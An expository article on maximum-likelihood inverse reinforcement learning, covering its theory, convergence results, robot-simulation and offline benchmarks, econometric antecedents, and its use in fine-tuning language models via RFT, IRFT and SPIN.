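# ML-IRL: maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning and its use in aligning language models

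## What does ML-IRL estimate, and how does the algorithm work?

Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning (ML-IRL) infers a reward function from a record of what an expert did in each situation. It searches for the reward whose optimal policy makes those actions most probable, and returns both the reward and the policy. Zeng, Li and colleagues introduced it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, with experiments on simulated robots. Members of the group later applied the idea to language models. The conference version is the one to cite, because the arXiv preprint has carried a withdrawal notice since 31 October 2022.

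### States, actions and rewards

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. At each step, an agent observes a state s (for a walking robot, its joint angles and speeds) and takes an action a (the torques on its joints). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

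Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return under a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from demonstrations.

Behaviour cloning is a simpler approach that fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, without estimating a reward. But the resulting policy is tied to the conditions in which the demonstrations were collected. If a robot loses the use of two legs, the expert's torques are wrong for it, but the goal of moving forward still applies, and reinforcement learning can find new torques to achieve it. Zeng and colleagues mainly want accurate rewards for this reason, since a reward can be used to predict the best policy under changed dynamics or to train on a new task. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that people find rewards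 hard to write down. Even a robot that uses camera images to put a peg in a hole needs a non-trivial reward function, whereas demonstrations of many tasks are easy to collect.

Most of this has a counterpart in language-model training. The prompt corresponds to the state and the response to the action. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of demonstrated responses, is behaviour cloning for text. Preference data, unlike demonstrations, consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better of the two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to these pairs and then optimises the language model against it.

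### Maximum-entropy IRL and its nested loop

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, the expert's included, so "find a reward that explains the behaviour" is too loose a request. One way to tighten it starts from features φ(s,a), such as forward speed or energy used, and looks for a policy whose expected discounted feature totals equal the expert's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, such a policy earns the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are. Many policies pass this test too. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, picks the most random of them:

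maximise over π: H(π) = E_π[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

subject to: E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ) ] = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ) ]

As Gleave and Toyer point out, this randomness lets the model treat an expert's slips as random mistakes, so an imperfect demonstration has a low but nonzero probability.

The usual way to solve this problem attaches a weight to each feature constraint, and the weights θ define a reward function θ·φ. The algorithm computes the optimal policy for a fixed θ, compares that policy's feature totals with the expert's, adjusts θ slightly and repeats. Each adjustment requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains that this scales badly because a grid of spacing h over a d-dimensional state space has on the order of h⁻ᵈ cells, and the inner loop has to sweep all of them repeatedly. With ten grid points per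 dimension, a ten-dimensional state space has ten billion cells.

Other researchers had already found ways to avoid the loop, but Zeng and colleagues argue that each has a drawback. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and rewards the policy for fooling it. They object that this reward signal depends on the current policy and environment, so it is usually useless for a new task, and that adversarial training is unstable. Kang's analysis supports the point about reuse. The ideal classifier measures how much more often the expert visits a state and action than the policy does, so once the two match, it gives every state and action the same score.

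Another method, f-IRL, adjusts the reward so that the policy visits states about as often as the expert does. It runs in a single loop in practice, but the reward must depend only on the state, and the method was introduced without a proof that the loop converges.

IQ-Learn learns a soft Q-function and derives both the policy and the reward from it, rather than estimating the reward separately. A soft Q-function gives the expected discounted reward plus future policy entropy after taking a given action in a given state. Zeng and colleagues object that the learned function depends on the environment's dynamics and does not strictly satisfy the equation that ties a soft Q-function to its reward. But IQ-Learn defines its reward so that this equation holds by construction. Kang instead criticizes IQ-Learn because many soft Q-functions fit the expert equally well, and the choice among them comes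 from a penalty term rather than from the data. Kang's criticism is more worrying for ML-IRL, which has the same ambiguity.

### The root in econometrics

Economists had studied the same estimation problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. The classic case is John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace a bus engine, and later work applied the approach to retirement, car ownership and women's decisions about mammograms. Rust's algorithm has the same nested structure. It solves the decision problem for one candidate set of parameters, computes the likelihood of the observed choices, then changes the parameters and solves the problem again. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2022), the longer journal version of the ML-IRL paper, starts from this literature and presents its algorithm as a solution to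 the economists' problem too.

In the economists' model, the agent always takes the best action, but its choices look random to the analyst, who cannot see the private shock included in each action's payoff. In maximum-entropy IRL, the agent randomises because it receives a bonus for entropy. Kang proves that both models imply the same action probabilities if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and unit scale, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

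### The bilevel problem

ML-IRL keeps the entropy bonus and replaces feature matching with a likelihood. Write r(s,a;θ) for a reward function with adjustable parameters θ, which may be the weights of a neural network. The problem has two levels:

upper level: maximise over θ: L(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ]

lower level: π_θ = the policy π that maximises E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ;θ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

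The lower level finds the best policy for a candidate reward when the entropy H of the policy's action probabilities is added to that reward at every step. The upper level scores the candidate by how probable that policy makes the expert's actions. The full likelihood of a trajectory would also include the environment's transition probabilities, but these do not depend on θ, so L omits them. Strictly, L is a weighted log-likelihood, because discounting gives later actions less weight.

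Behaviour cloning maximises much the same quantity, but ML-IRL is restricted to policies that are optimal for some reward in the chosen family, so what the policy does in one state limits what it can do in others.

The entropy bonus makes the solution of the lower level unique and gives it a convenient form:

π_θ(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

Here Q is the soft Q-function, which satisfies Q(s,a) = r(s,a;θ) + γ E[V(s′)], and V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s,b) is the value of state s.

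### The gradient and the duality theorem

These formulas also yield the gradient of the likelihood. Since log π_θ(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), substituting the expression for Q turns L into a sum in which each state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the value of the starting state:

L(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ;θ) ] − E[ V(s₀) ]

The likelihood is thus the expert's return under the candidate reward, minus the best return plus entropy that any policy could obtain under it. Differentiating the expert's return is easy. The derivative of V(s₀) is an average of the derivatives of Q, weighted by the policy's own action probabilities, and applying the same rule at each later state in turn gives an expectation over the policy's whole trajectory. The result is:

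∇L(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ;θ) ] − E_{π_θ}[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ;θ) ]

A step along this gradient raises the reward for behavior the expert shows more often than the policy does, and lowers it for behavior the expert shows less often.

The cancellation is exact only if the expert's recorded transitions follow the true dynamics on average, and in a small set of demonstrations they will not do so exactly. In the journal version, Zeng and colleagues therefore maximise the simplified expression directly. They show that the gap between this expression and the true likelihood shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations.

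With a linear reward, r = θ·φ(s,a), the gradient is the expert's feature totals minus the policy's. It is zero exactly when the two match, which is the constraint in maximum-entropy IRL. Zeng and colleagues prove that ML-IRL with a linear reward is the Lagrangian dual of maximum-entropy IRL. The dual of a constrained problem is a second optimisation problem whose unknowns are the weights on the first problem's constraints, and here those weights are the reward parameters. They also prove strong duality, meaning that the two problems have the same optimal value. The printed theorem gives this as L(θ*) = H(π*), but the derivation in the preprint's appendix yields −L(θ*) = H(π*). The minus sign is needed because a log-probability cannot be positive and the entropy of a choice among discrete actions cannot be negative.

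When the reward is linear, L is concave, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global maximum. Neither property carries over to a neural-network reward. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching justification also fails for a non-linear reward, although using one "does still appear to work well in practice".

### Algorithm 1

The gradient formula calls for trajectories from the optimal policy π_θ, and computing that policy afresh for every θ would bring back the nested loop. The algorithm of Zeng and colleagues improves the policy once and moves on. Each round k has four steps:

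1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward, and set the new policy to π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ exp Q(s,a). This is one step of soft policy iteration.
2. Draw one expert trajectory from the demonstrations.
3. Run the new policy in the environment and record one trajectory.
4. Add up the discounted reward gradients γᵗ∇r along each trajectory, subtract the policy's total from the expert's to get g_k, and set θ_{k+1} = θ_k + αg_k, where α is the step size.

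The gradient estimate is biased because the sampled policy lags behind the optimal one. Under a fixed reward, repeated policy steps shrink the gap to the optimal policy geometrically, so if the reward step size α is small enough, the policy can stay close to optimal as the reward changes. The paper uses this to prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point at a known rate.

"One policy step" is also somewhat idealised, since nobody can compute an exact soft Q-function for a complicated robot. In its experiments, the group replaced this step with several updates of soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Each round starts from the previous round's networks, trains for ten episodes in the simulator, and then compares five trajectories from the policy with expert trajectories. This is much more than a single update, but the policy doesn't have to converge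 before the reward is updated.

### An example with three actions

Take one state, one step and three actions, which the expert chooses with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Give each action its own reward parameter, start all three at zero, and set the step size to 1. With no future to consider, the soft Q-function equals the reward, so the policy step finds the optimal policy exactly. At zero reward that policy is uniform. The gradient is the expert's probabilities minus the policy's:

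(0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) = (0.367, −0.133, −0.233)

These numbers become the new rewards. Exponentiating and normalising them gives the next policy, about (0.464, 0.281, 0.255), and the process continues:

| Reward steps taken | Rewards | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
| 1 | (0.367, −0.133, −0.233) | (0.464, 0.281, 0.255) |
| 2 | (0.603, −0.215, −0.388) | (0.552, 0.244, 0.205) |
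| Limit | (1.066, −0.187, −0.880) | (0.700, 0.200, 0.100) |

At the limit, the log-likelihood is −0.802 and the policy's entropy is 0.802, as the corrected duality formula requires. The table uses exact averages, whereas Algorithm 1 would draw one action from the expert and one from the policy. If the expert's draw were the first action and the policy's were the third, the step would be (1, 0, −1). Only the average over many draws equals the gradient above. Behaviour cloning would reach the same final policy by counting the expert's actions. The reward adds nothing to the policy in this small problem because no action leads to another state.

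### What demonstrations cannot determine

Adding 5 to all three rewards leaves the policy unchanged, because every exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels in the normalisation. The rewards (6.066, 4.813, 4.120) therefore fit the expert's behaviour exactly as well as those in the last row of the table. The entries of the gradient always sum to zero here, so rewards that start with an average of zero keep that average. The additive constant therefore comes from the starting point, not the data. The scale of the rewards is also set by convention. Doubling both the rewards and the weight on the entropy bonus doesn't change the policy, and ML-IRL sets that weight to 1.

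With several states there is more freedom. Kang sets out a classical result from econometrics: for any bounded function Φ of the state, the reward

r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)|s,a]

has the same optimal policy as r, and no other kind of change to the reward has this property. Adding a constant is the special case in which Φ is constant. Because all these rewards predict identical demonstrations, no estimator can choose among them on that evidence, and this holds for ML-IRL as much as for IQ-Learn.

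This ambiguity affects the argument for inferring rewards at all. The extra term contains an average over next states under the original dynamics, and its effects cancel out in the original environment. They may not cancel once the dynamics change, so two rewards that explained the expert's behaviour equally well can then lead to different behaviour.

The demonstrations alone don't determine the reward, so further assumptions or information are needed. Econometricians usually assume that they know the reward of one reference action in every state. In Rust's study, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost is taken as given. The journal version by Zeng and colleagues shows that this assumption gives a unique solution when the reward is linear. For transfer to new environments, the conference paper recommends rewards that depend only on the state. This removes much of the ambiguity, although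 Kang notes that even these rewards are determined up to a constant only when the environment's transitions meet a further condition. Gleave and Toyer note that asking people to compare behaviours can resolve the ambiguity in states the expert never visited, but this requires more work from the people asked.

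## What do the theorems and robot experiments show, with and without access to the environment?

### The convergence theorem

Zeng and colleagues prove that the bias in Algorithm 1's gradient is limited if two assumptions hold. The first is fast mixing, meaning that the influence of the starting state decays geometrically under any policy. The second is that the reward function's gradient with respect to θ is bounded and does not change abruptly as θ changes.

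The proof tracks a gap e_k between two soft Q-functions under the current reward, one for the current policy and one for the optimal policy:

e_k ≤ γ e_{k−1} + 2L_q ‖θ_k − θ_{k−1}‖

Each policy step shrinks the gap between the policy and its target by a factor of γ. Each reward step moves the target, which widens the gap in proportion to the distance moved (L_q measures how strongly the soft Q-function responds to θ). If the reward moves at a steady pace, the gap levels off at a value proportional to the reward's step size. The policy must therefore move on a faster timescale than the reward.

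To arrange this, the theorem sets the step size to α₀/K^σ, where K is the total number of rounds and σ lies between 0 and 1. A larger σ keeps the policy closer to optimal, but the reward then needs more rounds to get anywhere. The best balance is σ = 1/2, which gives:

average of ‖log π_{k+1} − log π_{θ_k}‖_∞ = O(K^(−1/2))

average of ‖∇L(θ_k)‖² = O(K^(−1/2))

The first quantity is the largest error in any log action probability, and the second is the squared gradient of the likelihood. Running four times as many rounds halves both bounds, but halving the bound on the gradient itself takes sixteen times as many. Both bounds apply to averages over the whole run, so they guarantee that some round was good, but not necessarily the last one.

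The rate also omits large constants. Under the paper's own bounds, the inequality above allows the gap to level off as high as 4αL_r²/(1−γ)³, where L_r is the bound on the reward's gradient. With γ = 0.99, dividing by (1−γ)³ multiplies this value by a million. The theorem describes how the error scales, but it is unsuitable for estimating training time.

With a neural-network reward, the theorem guarantees convergence only to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, so the algorithm may end with a reward that explains the demonstrations much worse than another reward would.

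The theorem assumes exact soft Q-functions and a finite set of actions, so it also does not cover the soft actor-critic version used in the experiments, where the robots' torques are continuous. The reward networks in the experiments also break the smoothness assumption because they use ReLU units, which output max(0, x) and whose gradient jumps at zero. In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, a follow-up from largely the same group, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the soft actor-critic version "lacks a convergence guarantee".

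### Global optimality for very wide networks

The follow-up tries to fix both weaknesses. It replaces the exact soft Q-function with a learned one, updated by a single soft Q-learning step per round. The Q-function and the reward are both two-layer ReLU networks of width m, and training changes only their first layer.

When m is very large, the reward from such a network is nearly linear in the network's parameters near their starting values. For a fixed policy, the objective is therefore concave up to a term of order 1/√m, much as in the linear case. In the limit of infinite width, any stationary point is a global maximum of the likelihood.

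The single-loop convergence rate drops to K^(−1/8), so halving the bound requires multiplying the number of rounds by 256 instead of by four. A nested version, which runs k+2 Q-learning steps in round k, achieves K^(−1/4). But its total number of steps grows as K², so the two versions converge at the same rate when measured in total steps.

The result again requires fast mixing, plus two technical conditions. The first keeps the soft Q-learning update a contraction, meaning that it always brings two candidate Q-functions closer together. Zhang and colleagues call this condition strong. The second prevents the visited states and actions from clustering near a plane through the origin. They leave networks of finite width to future work. Their experiments use layers of 64 units and soft actor-critic, a setup very different from the one the theorem assumes.

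The paper's bound on the number of demonstrations is hard to accept as stated because it falls with the square of the network's width. For a likelihood gap of 0.1 with 95% confidence and γ = 0.99, the bound is about seven demonstrations at a width of 1,000 and less than one at a width of 10,000. Different rewards can predict the same behaviour, so the paper assumes that the true reward of one action is already known.

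### Imitation with one demonstration

Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL in 2022 on five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. Each method received one expert trajectory. The scores are returns under the true reward, averaged over six random seeds with 20 trajectories each. One version of ML-IRL learned a reward that depends only on the state, and another learned one that depends on both the state and the action.

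On Ant, the state-action version of ML-IRL scored 4,984, compared with 4,572 for f-IRL, 760 for behaviour cloning and 5,926 for the expert. Its lead over f-IRL is more than twice the reported spread of either method. On Hopper, ML-IRL scored 3,122 and f-IRL scored 3,075, a difference too small to mean much given their spreads of 287 and 237.

On each of the five robots, one of the two ML-IRL versions came first, but neither version came first on all five. f-IRL beat the state-only version on Walker and the state-action version on Half-Cheetah and Humanoid (by three points on Humanoid).

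ML-IRL's advantage is also less consistent with more data. The paper's appendix repeats the comparison with 5 and 10 trajectories, and f-IRL leads in three of those ten settings: Walker with 5, and Hopper and Humanoid with 10. ML-IRL gains little from the extra trajectories, and its state-action version scores lower on Hopper with 10 (2,943) than with 1.

The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues describes nearly the same network sizes, step sizes and training schedule as the two earlier versions, yet it reports a score of 5,075 for ML-IRL on Half-Cheetah, where they reported 4,087 and 4,473. The baseline scores also changed. In 2022 the group ran IQ-Learn on Hopper, found it unstable and reported 2,981. The follow-up uses the 3,546 from IQ-Learn's original paper, which is higher than the 3,263 it reports for its own method. The scores seem to depend on implementation, so differences of a few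 hundred points between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

### Moving the reward to a disabled ant

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a learned reward still works when the dynamics change. They learned a state-only reward from a normal simulated ant, then used it to train an ant with two disabled legs. For comparison, they also trained a disabled ant on the true reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a competing method related to GAIL, tries to separate the reward from the dynamics.

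| Method | Reward learned on the normal ant | Reward learned on the disabled ant from the normal ant's demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| ML-IRL (state-only) | 187.69 | 221.51 |
| f-IRL | 156.45 | 188.85 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.39 |
| IQ-Learn | −1.04 | −11.78 |
| True reward | 320.15 | 320.15 |

ML-IRL transferred best, but its reward produced only 59% of the return that the true reward did. So the learned reward was still useful on the disabled ant, but learning a new one there from the old demonstrations worked better. That requires still having the demonstrations and being able to run the new robot. The experiment tested one change to one robot, and the paper reports no spread for these averages.

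### Learning without the environment

All of these experiments let the algorithm try out each new policy in the simulator. Trying out policies in a real hospital or on a real road is unacceptable because a bad one can hurt people. Zeng, Li and colleagues therefore developed Offline ML-IRL, which learns from recorded data alone (*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, 2024, first presented at NeurIPS in 2023).

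It uses two datasets. One contains expert trajectories. The other is a larger collection of transitions (s, a, s′), which can come from much worse policies, since its job is only to show how the environment responds. The method works as follows:

1. Train several neural networks on the transitions. Each predicts the next state as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance. Together they form the world model, P̂.
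2. Define a penalty U(s,a) from the model's uncertainty. One version takes the largest variance that any network in the ensemble predicts, with a minus sign.
3. Improve the policy inside the world model, where it earns the current reward plus U plus the usual entropy bonus.
4. Compare an expert trajectory with a trajectory from the model, and update the reward with the same gradient as before. Return to step 3.

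The penalty discourages the policy from entering regions where the model is unreliable. Without it, a policy trained in a learned model tends to exploit the model's mistakes. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a robot can gain speed by falling over, the policy will learn to fall over. For step 3, the implementation uses MOPO, an existing offline reinforcement learning method, and runs it for 20 simulated episodes between reward updates.

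### Why the data need cover only the expert's territory

The expert acted in the real environment P, but the learned policy plans in the model P̂, so the cancellation that simplified the likelihood in the online case leaves a remainder:

L(θ) = L̂(θ) + γ/(1−γ) · E_expert[ Σ_{s′} V(s′) ( P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) ) ]

L̂ is the expert's return under the candidate reward plus penalty, minus the value of the starting state in the model. The algorithm maximises L̂ because it can compute the gradient of L̂. The difference between L and L̂ is an average over the states and actions that the expert visits, so L̂ approximates L well if the model is accurate there, even if it is poor elsewhere.

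For a finite number of states, Zeng and colleagues derive a sample size from this. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of transitions needed grows with the product of the number of state-action pairs and the number of states the expert visits, divided by the square of the permitted error ε. With enough data, the reward that maximises L̂ has a likelihood within ε of the best achievable. For linear rewards, they prove the same guarantee for any stationary point. A separate theorem gives the familiar K^(−1/2) convergence, plus a term for errors in the soft Q-function that the 2022 theorem did not include.

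The guarantee bounds the gap in likelihood. If the expert's policy is optimal for some reward in the chosen family, a small gap means that the learned policy is close to the expert's, but the learned reward can still be far from the true one.

The learned model makes this worse. Suppose an expert driver never leaves the road, and the model wrongly predicts that the grass verge is fast and safe. The policy will drive on the verge in simulation, and the gradient will lower the reward there because the expert never does so. The final reward may explain the expert's driving well, but it contains a correction for the model's mistake that would be wrong in a better model.

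The penalty is supposed to prevent some of this, but the theorems require only that it be bounded. They would hold without a penalty, so the evidence for using one comes from experiments. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid designing a penalty by estimating the expert's beliefs about the dynamics jointly with the reward. When the prior treats those beliefs as highly accurate, their method trains the policy against worst-case dynamics outside the data, which makes the policy cautious there.

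### Results on recorded robot data

Zeng and colleagues tested Offline ML-IRL on D4RL, a public benchmark of recorded robot data, with three robots and three kinds of transition data. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" data come from the training history of such a policy, and "medium-expert" data combine medium data with transitions from an expert-level policy. Each setting has five expert trajectories, which Zeng and colleagues report as 5,000 demonstrations because they count each transition separately.

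The baselines were behaviour cloning, ValueDICE (which aims to match how often the expert visits each state and action) and CLARE, another offline method that uses a learned model.

| Robot | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Best rival in each setting | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 3,073; 3,073; 3,350 | 3,512 |
| Half-Cheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 in all three | 12,175 |
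| Walker | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 3,191 in all three | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL has the best average score in six of the nine settings, all except the three on Hopper. On Hopper, it scores lowest of the four methods with medium data but is only three points behind CLARE with medium-expert data. The Half-Cheetah results are the most convincing because the lead is large and the score rises as the data cover more of the expert's behavior, as the theory predicts. The lead on Walker is less certain because ValueDICE's scores vary so much between seeds (a spread of 1,888).

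Behaviour cloning and ValueDICE used only the expert trajectories, while Offline ML-IRL also had the transition data. Its lead over them therefore reflects both the extra data and the method. CLARE had both datasets and still scored below 850 on Half-Cheetah in every setting. The paper's explanation is that CLARE imitates all the data, most of which isn't from the expert.

These experiments also cast doubt on the behaviour-cloning scores from 2022. With ten trajectories on Hopper, behaviour cloning scored 378 in the earlier paper and 3,237 in this one, though the experts in both earned about 3,500. Differences in the expert data may explain part of the gap, but ML-IRL's huge leads over behaviour cloning in 2022 probably owe more to the baseline's low scores than to ML-IRL itself. With ten trajectories, behaviour cloning also beats Offline ML-IRL on Hopper with medium and medium-replay data.

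A last experiment used the reward learned with medium-expert data to label the medium-replay transitions, then trained a new policy on them. The results were similar to those from running Offline ML-IRL directly. This shows that the reward works on data it wasn't learned from, but the robot and its dynamics stayed the same, so this was a much easier test than the one with the disabled ant.

### Is it an old econometric method with neural networks?

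Kang calls Offline ML-IRL "essentially a parametric, neural re-skinning" of an estimator that the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993. Hotz and Miller wanted to avoid solving the decision problem again for every candidate reward. They first estimate how often people choose each action in each state. Under the standard model, these probabilities reveal differences in the soft Q-function directly:

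log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

If the reward of one reference action is known, the remaining values and rewards follow from these differences and an estimate of the transition probabilities.

Offline ML-IRL proposes a reward, improves a policy for that reward and changes the reward to make the expert's actions more probable. This is much closer to Rust's method than to the Hotz-Miller estimator, because it never estimates the choice probabilities first and then inverts them. Kang points out that Offline ML-IRL and the Hotz-Miller estimator both fit a transition model and alternate between computing values and fitting behaviour, but according to the same lecture note, Rust's method does both too. In their journal paper, Zeng and colleagues contrast their approach with Hotz and Miller's, whose first step they expect to work badly in high dimensions because the data contain too few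 choices in each state.

Some details in the lecture note don't match the offline paper either. Kang describes a penalty on the value function and a theorem that bounds the error in the reward. In the paper, the penalty is based on the model's uncertainty and added to the reward, and the theorem bounds the likelihood. The note also describes a fully nested procedure, whereas the paper alternates partial policy updates with reward updates.

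Kang's practical objection is stronger than the historical one. Offline ML-IRL depends on estimating transitions, which gets much harder as the number of state dimensions grows. Its sample-size theorem doesn't resolve this problem, because it covers only finite state spaces and the robots' states are continuous. Kang has an interest in the objection, having co-developed a rival estimator that needs no transition model, but the objection is still valid. The older method also has one advantage over Offline ML-IRL, because it assumes a known reference reward that can determine the other rewards. Without that assumption, Offline ML-IRL leaves them ambiguous.

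## How is ML-IRL applied to language models, and does it differ from supervised fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a language model requires no world model, because the episode ends after a single action, the response. This removes the main obstacle to scaling Offline ML-IRL, but it also makes the problem resemble the earlier three-action example, where the reward added nothing to the policy. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* that learning a reward from demonstrations improves on SFT. The paper's six authors include all four who introduced ML-IRL.

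### The bilevel problem with a reference model

Write x for a prompt and y for a response. The problem again has two levels:

upper level: maximise over θ: ℓ(θ) = E_expert[ log π_θ(y|x) ]

lower level: π_θ = the policy π that maximises E_π[ r(x,y;θ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. This penalty replaces the entropy bonus of the robot version. If the reference model gave every response the same probability, the penalty and the bonus would differ only by a constant and the weight β. But most strings of text are nonsense, so a trained reference model is a much better starting point than a uniform one.

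The lower level has a closed-form solution:

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y;θ)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean scoring every possible response to the prompt, which is impossible in practice. Li and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that log Z(x) equals the highest value of E_π[r]/β − KL(π ‖ π_ref) that any policy can reach. Substituting this into the upper level gives a max-min problem:

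maximise over θ, minimise over π: E[ ( r(x,y;θ) − r(x,ỹ;θ) )/β + KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

Here y is a demonstrated response and ỹ is one that the policy π generates. The reward step raises the score of y relative to that of ỹ. The policy step then makes high-scoring responses more probable, which narrows the gap between the two scores. The gradient in θ is the original ML-IRL gradient for a one-step problem, divided by β. This comparison of responses resembles reward modelling in RLHF, except that the demonstration always counts as the better response and the policy's own response as the worse one.

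### RFT and IRFT

The first algorithm, Reward-learning Fine-Tune (RFT), trains a separate reward model. It runs for T rounds:

1. Sample prompts with their demonstrated responses, and generate a response to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Take K gradient steps on the reward model, raising the scores of demonstrations relative to generated responses.
3. Update the policy towards the closed-form solution for the new reward, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

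In their experiments, Li and colleagues set T to 1. They train the reward on the whole dataset, then optimise the policy against it once. This is the RLHF pipeline with text the model generates itself in place of the responses people rejected. It takes about as long as two runs of SFT plus the time to generate the responses.

The second algorithm, Implicit Reward-learning Fine-Tune (IRFT), does without a reward model. Rearranging the closed-form solution gives the reward in terms of the policy:

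r(x,y;θ) = β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two rewards are subtracted. IRFT therefore updates the language model directly, along the direction

∇ log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − ∇ log( π_θ(ỹ|x)/π_ref(ỹ|x) )

It needs no more memory than SFT, only extra time to generate text. Li and colleagues say RFT relates to IRFT as RLHF does to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model.

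### How IRFT contains SPIN

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) had already reached nearly the same algorithm as IRFT from a different starting point in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They describe self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) as a game between two copies of one model. The older copy generates responses to the prompts in an SFT dataset, and training teaches the newer copy to favour the human responses over the generated ones. The newer copy then becomes the generator for the next iteration. The loss applies a logistic function to the difference between the two log-ratios, and IRFT does the same in practice.

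With T = 1, IRFT generates all its responses from the starting model and is identical to SPIN's first iteration. With a larger T, it generates new responses more often. For T = 5 and two epochs (passes through the data), Li and colleagues split the training into five parts and generate new responses before each. They also treat T = 2, with two epochs per round, as equivalent to SPIN's second iteration. This match is less exact because SPIN replaces the reference model at every iteration and keeps the previous iteration's generated responses, while the printed IRFT algorithm keeps one fixed reference model and uses only new responses.

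Li and colleagues prove that the smallest expected squared gradient during training is at most of order 1/√(TK) + 1/T. The algorithms therefore approach a stationary point as T grows, but with T = 1 the bound does not approach zero, however large K is.

### Why the expected update is the SFT update

The upper level of the bilevel problem is the SFT objective, with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward. If the reward is unrestricted, almost every policy satisfies this constraint. Substituting the reward β log(π/π_ref) into the closed-form solution shows that π is optimal for it, provided π assigns zero probability to every response to which the reference model π_ref assigns zero probability. With an unrestricted reward, the bilevel problem and SFT therefore have the same best policy.

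The gradients agree too. The reference model is fixed, so its probabilities disappear from IRFT's update when one differentiates. What remains is the SFT gradient minus the average of ∇ log π_θ(ỹ|x) over the model's own responses. That average is zero:

Σ_ỹ π_θ(ỹ|x) ∇ log π_θ(ỹ|x) = Σ_ỹ ∇π_θ(ỹ|x) = ∇1 = 0

With fresh samples and no logistic function, the self-generated responses therefore add noise to each update but do not change its expected direction. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the linear version of SPIN. It compares the term these responses add to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every response, which gives an expected update of zero. The proof needs no assumption about the kind of model.

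So an advantage over SFT has to come from something that this argument leaves out.

### Bounded rewards, stale samples and the logistic function

Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage with one prompt and three possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the only demonstration is the third response. SFT, run to its optimum, puts all the probability on that response. If the reward must lie between 0 and R, ML-IRL gives it a probability of

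e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β))

With R/β = 2, this probability is 0.79, which leaves about 0.11 for each of the other two. The paper's table lists twice that for each, so its probabilities sum to more than one. Keeping some probability on responses outside the dataset seems sensible when the reference model is already good.

The effect comes entirely from the bound on the reward, and IRFT has no such bound. The probability rises to 0.987 at R/β = 5 and to 0.9999 at R/β = 10. Li and colleagues use β = 0.1 in their experiments, so even a reward range of R = 1 gives R/β = 10.

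Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, treat SPIN's unbounded reward as a defect. The model's own response is sometimes as good as the demonstration, but SPIN still labels it as worse, and an unbounded reward can overfit to that false label. They add a penalty on the squared reward, which keeps the optimal reward within a fixed range, and report consistent improvements over earlier self-play methods.

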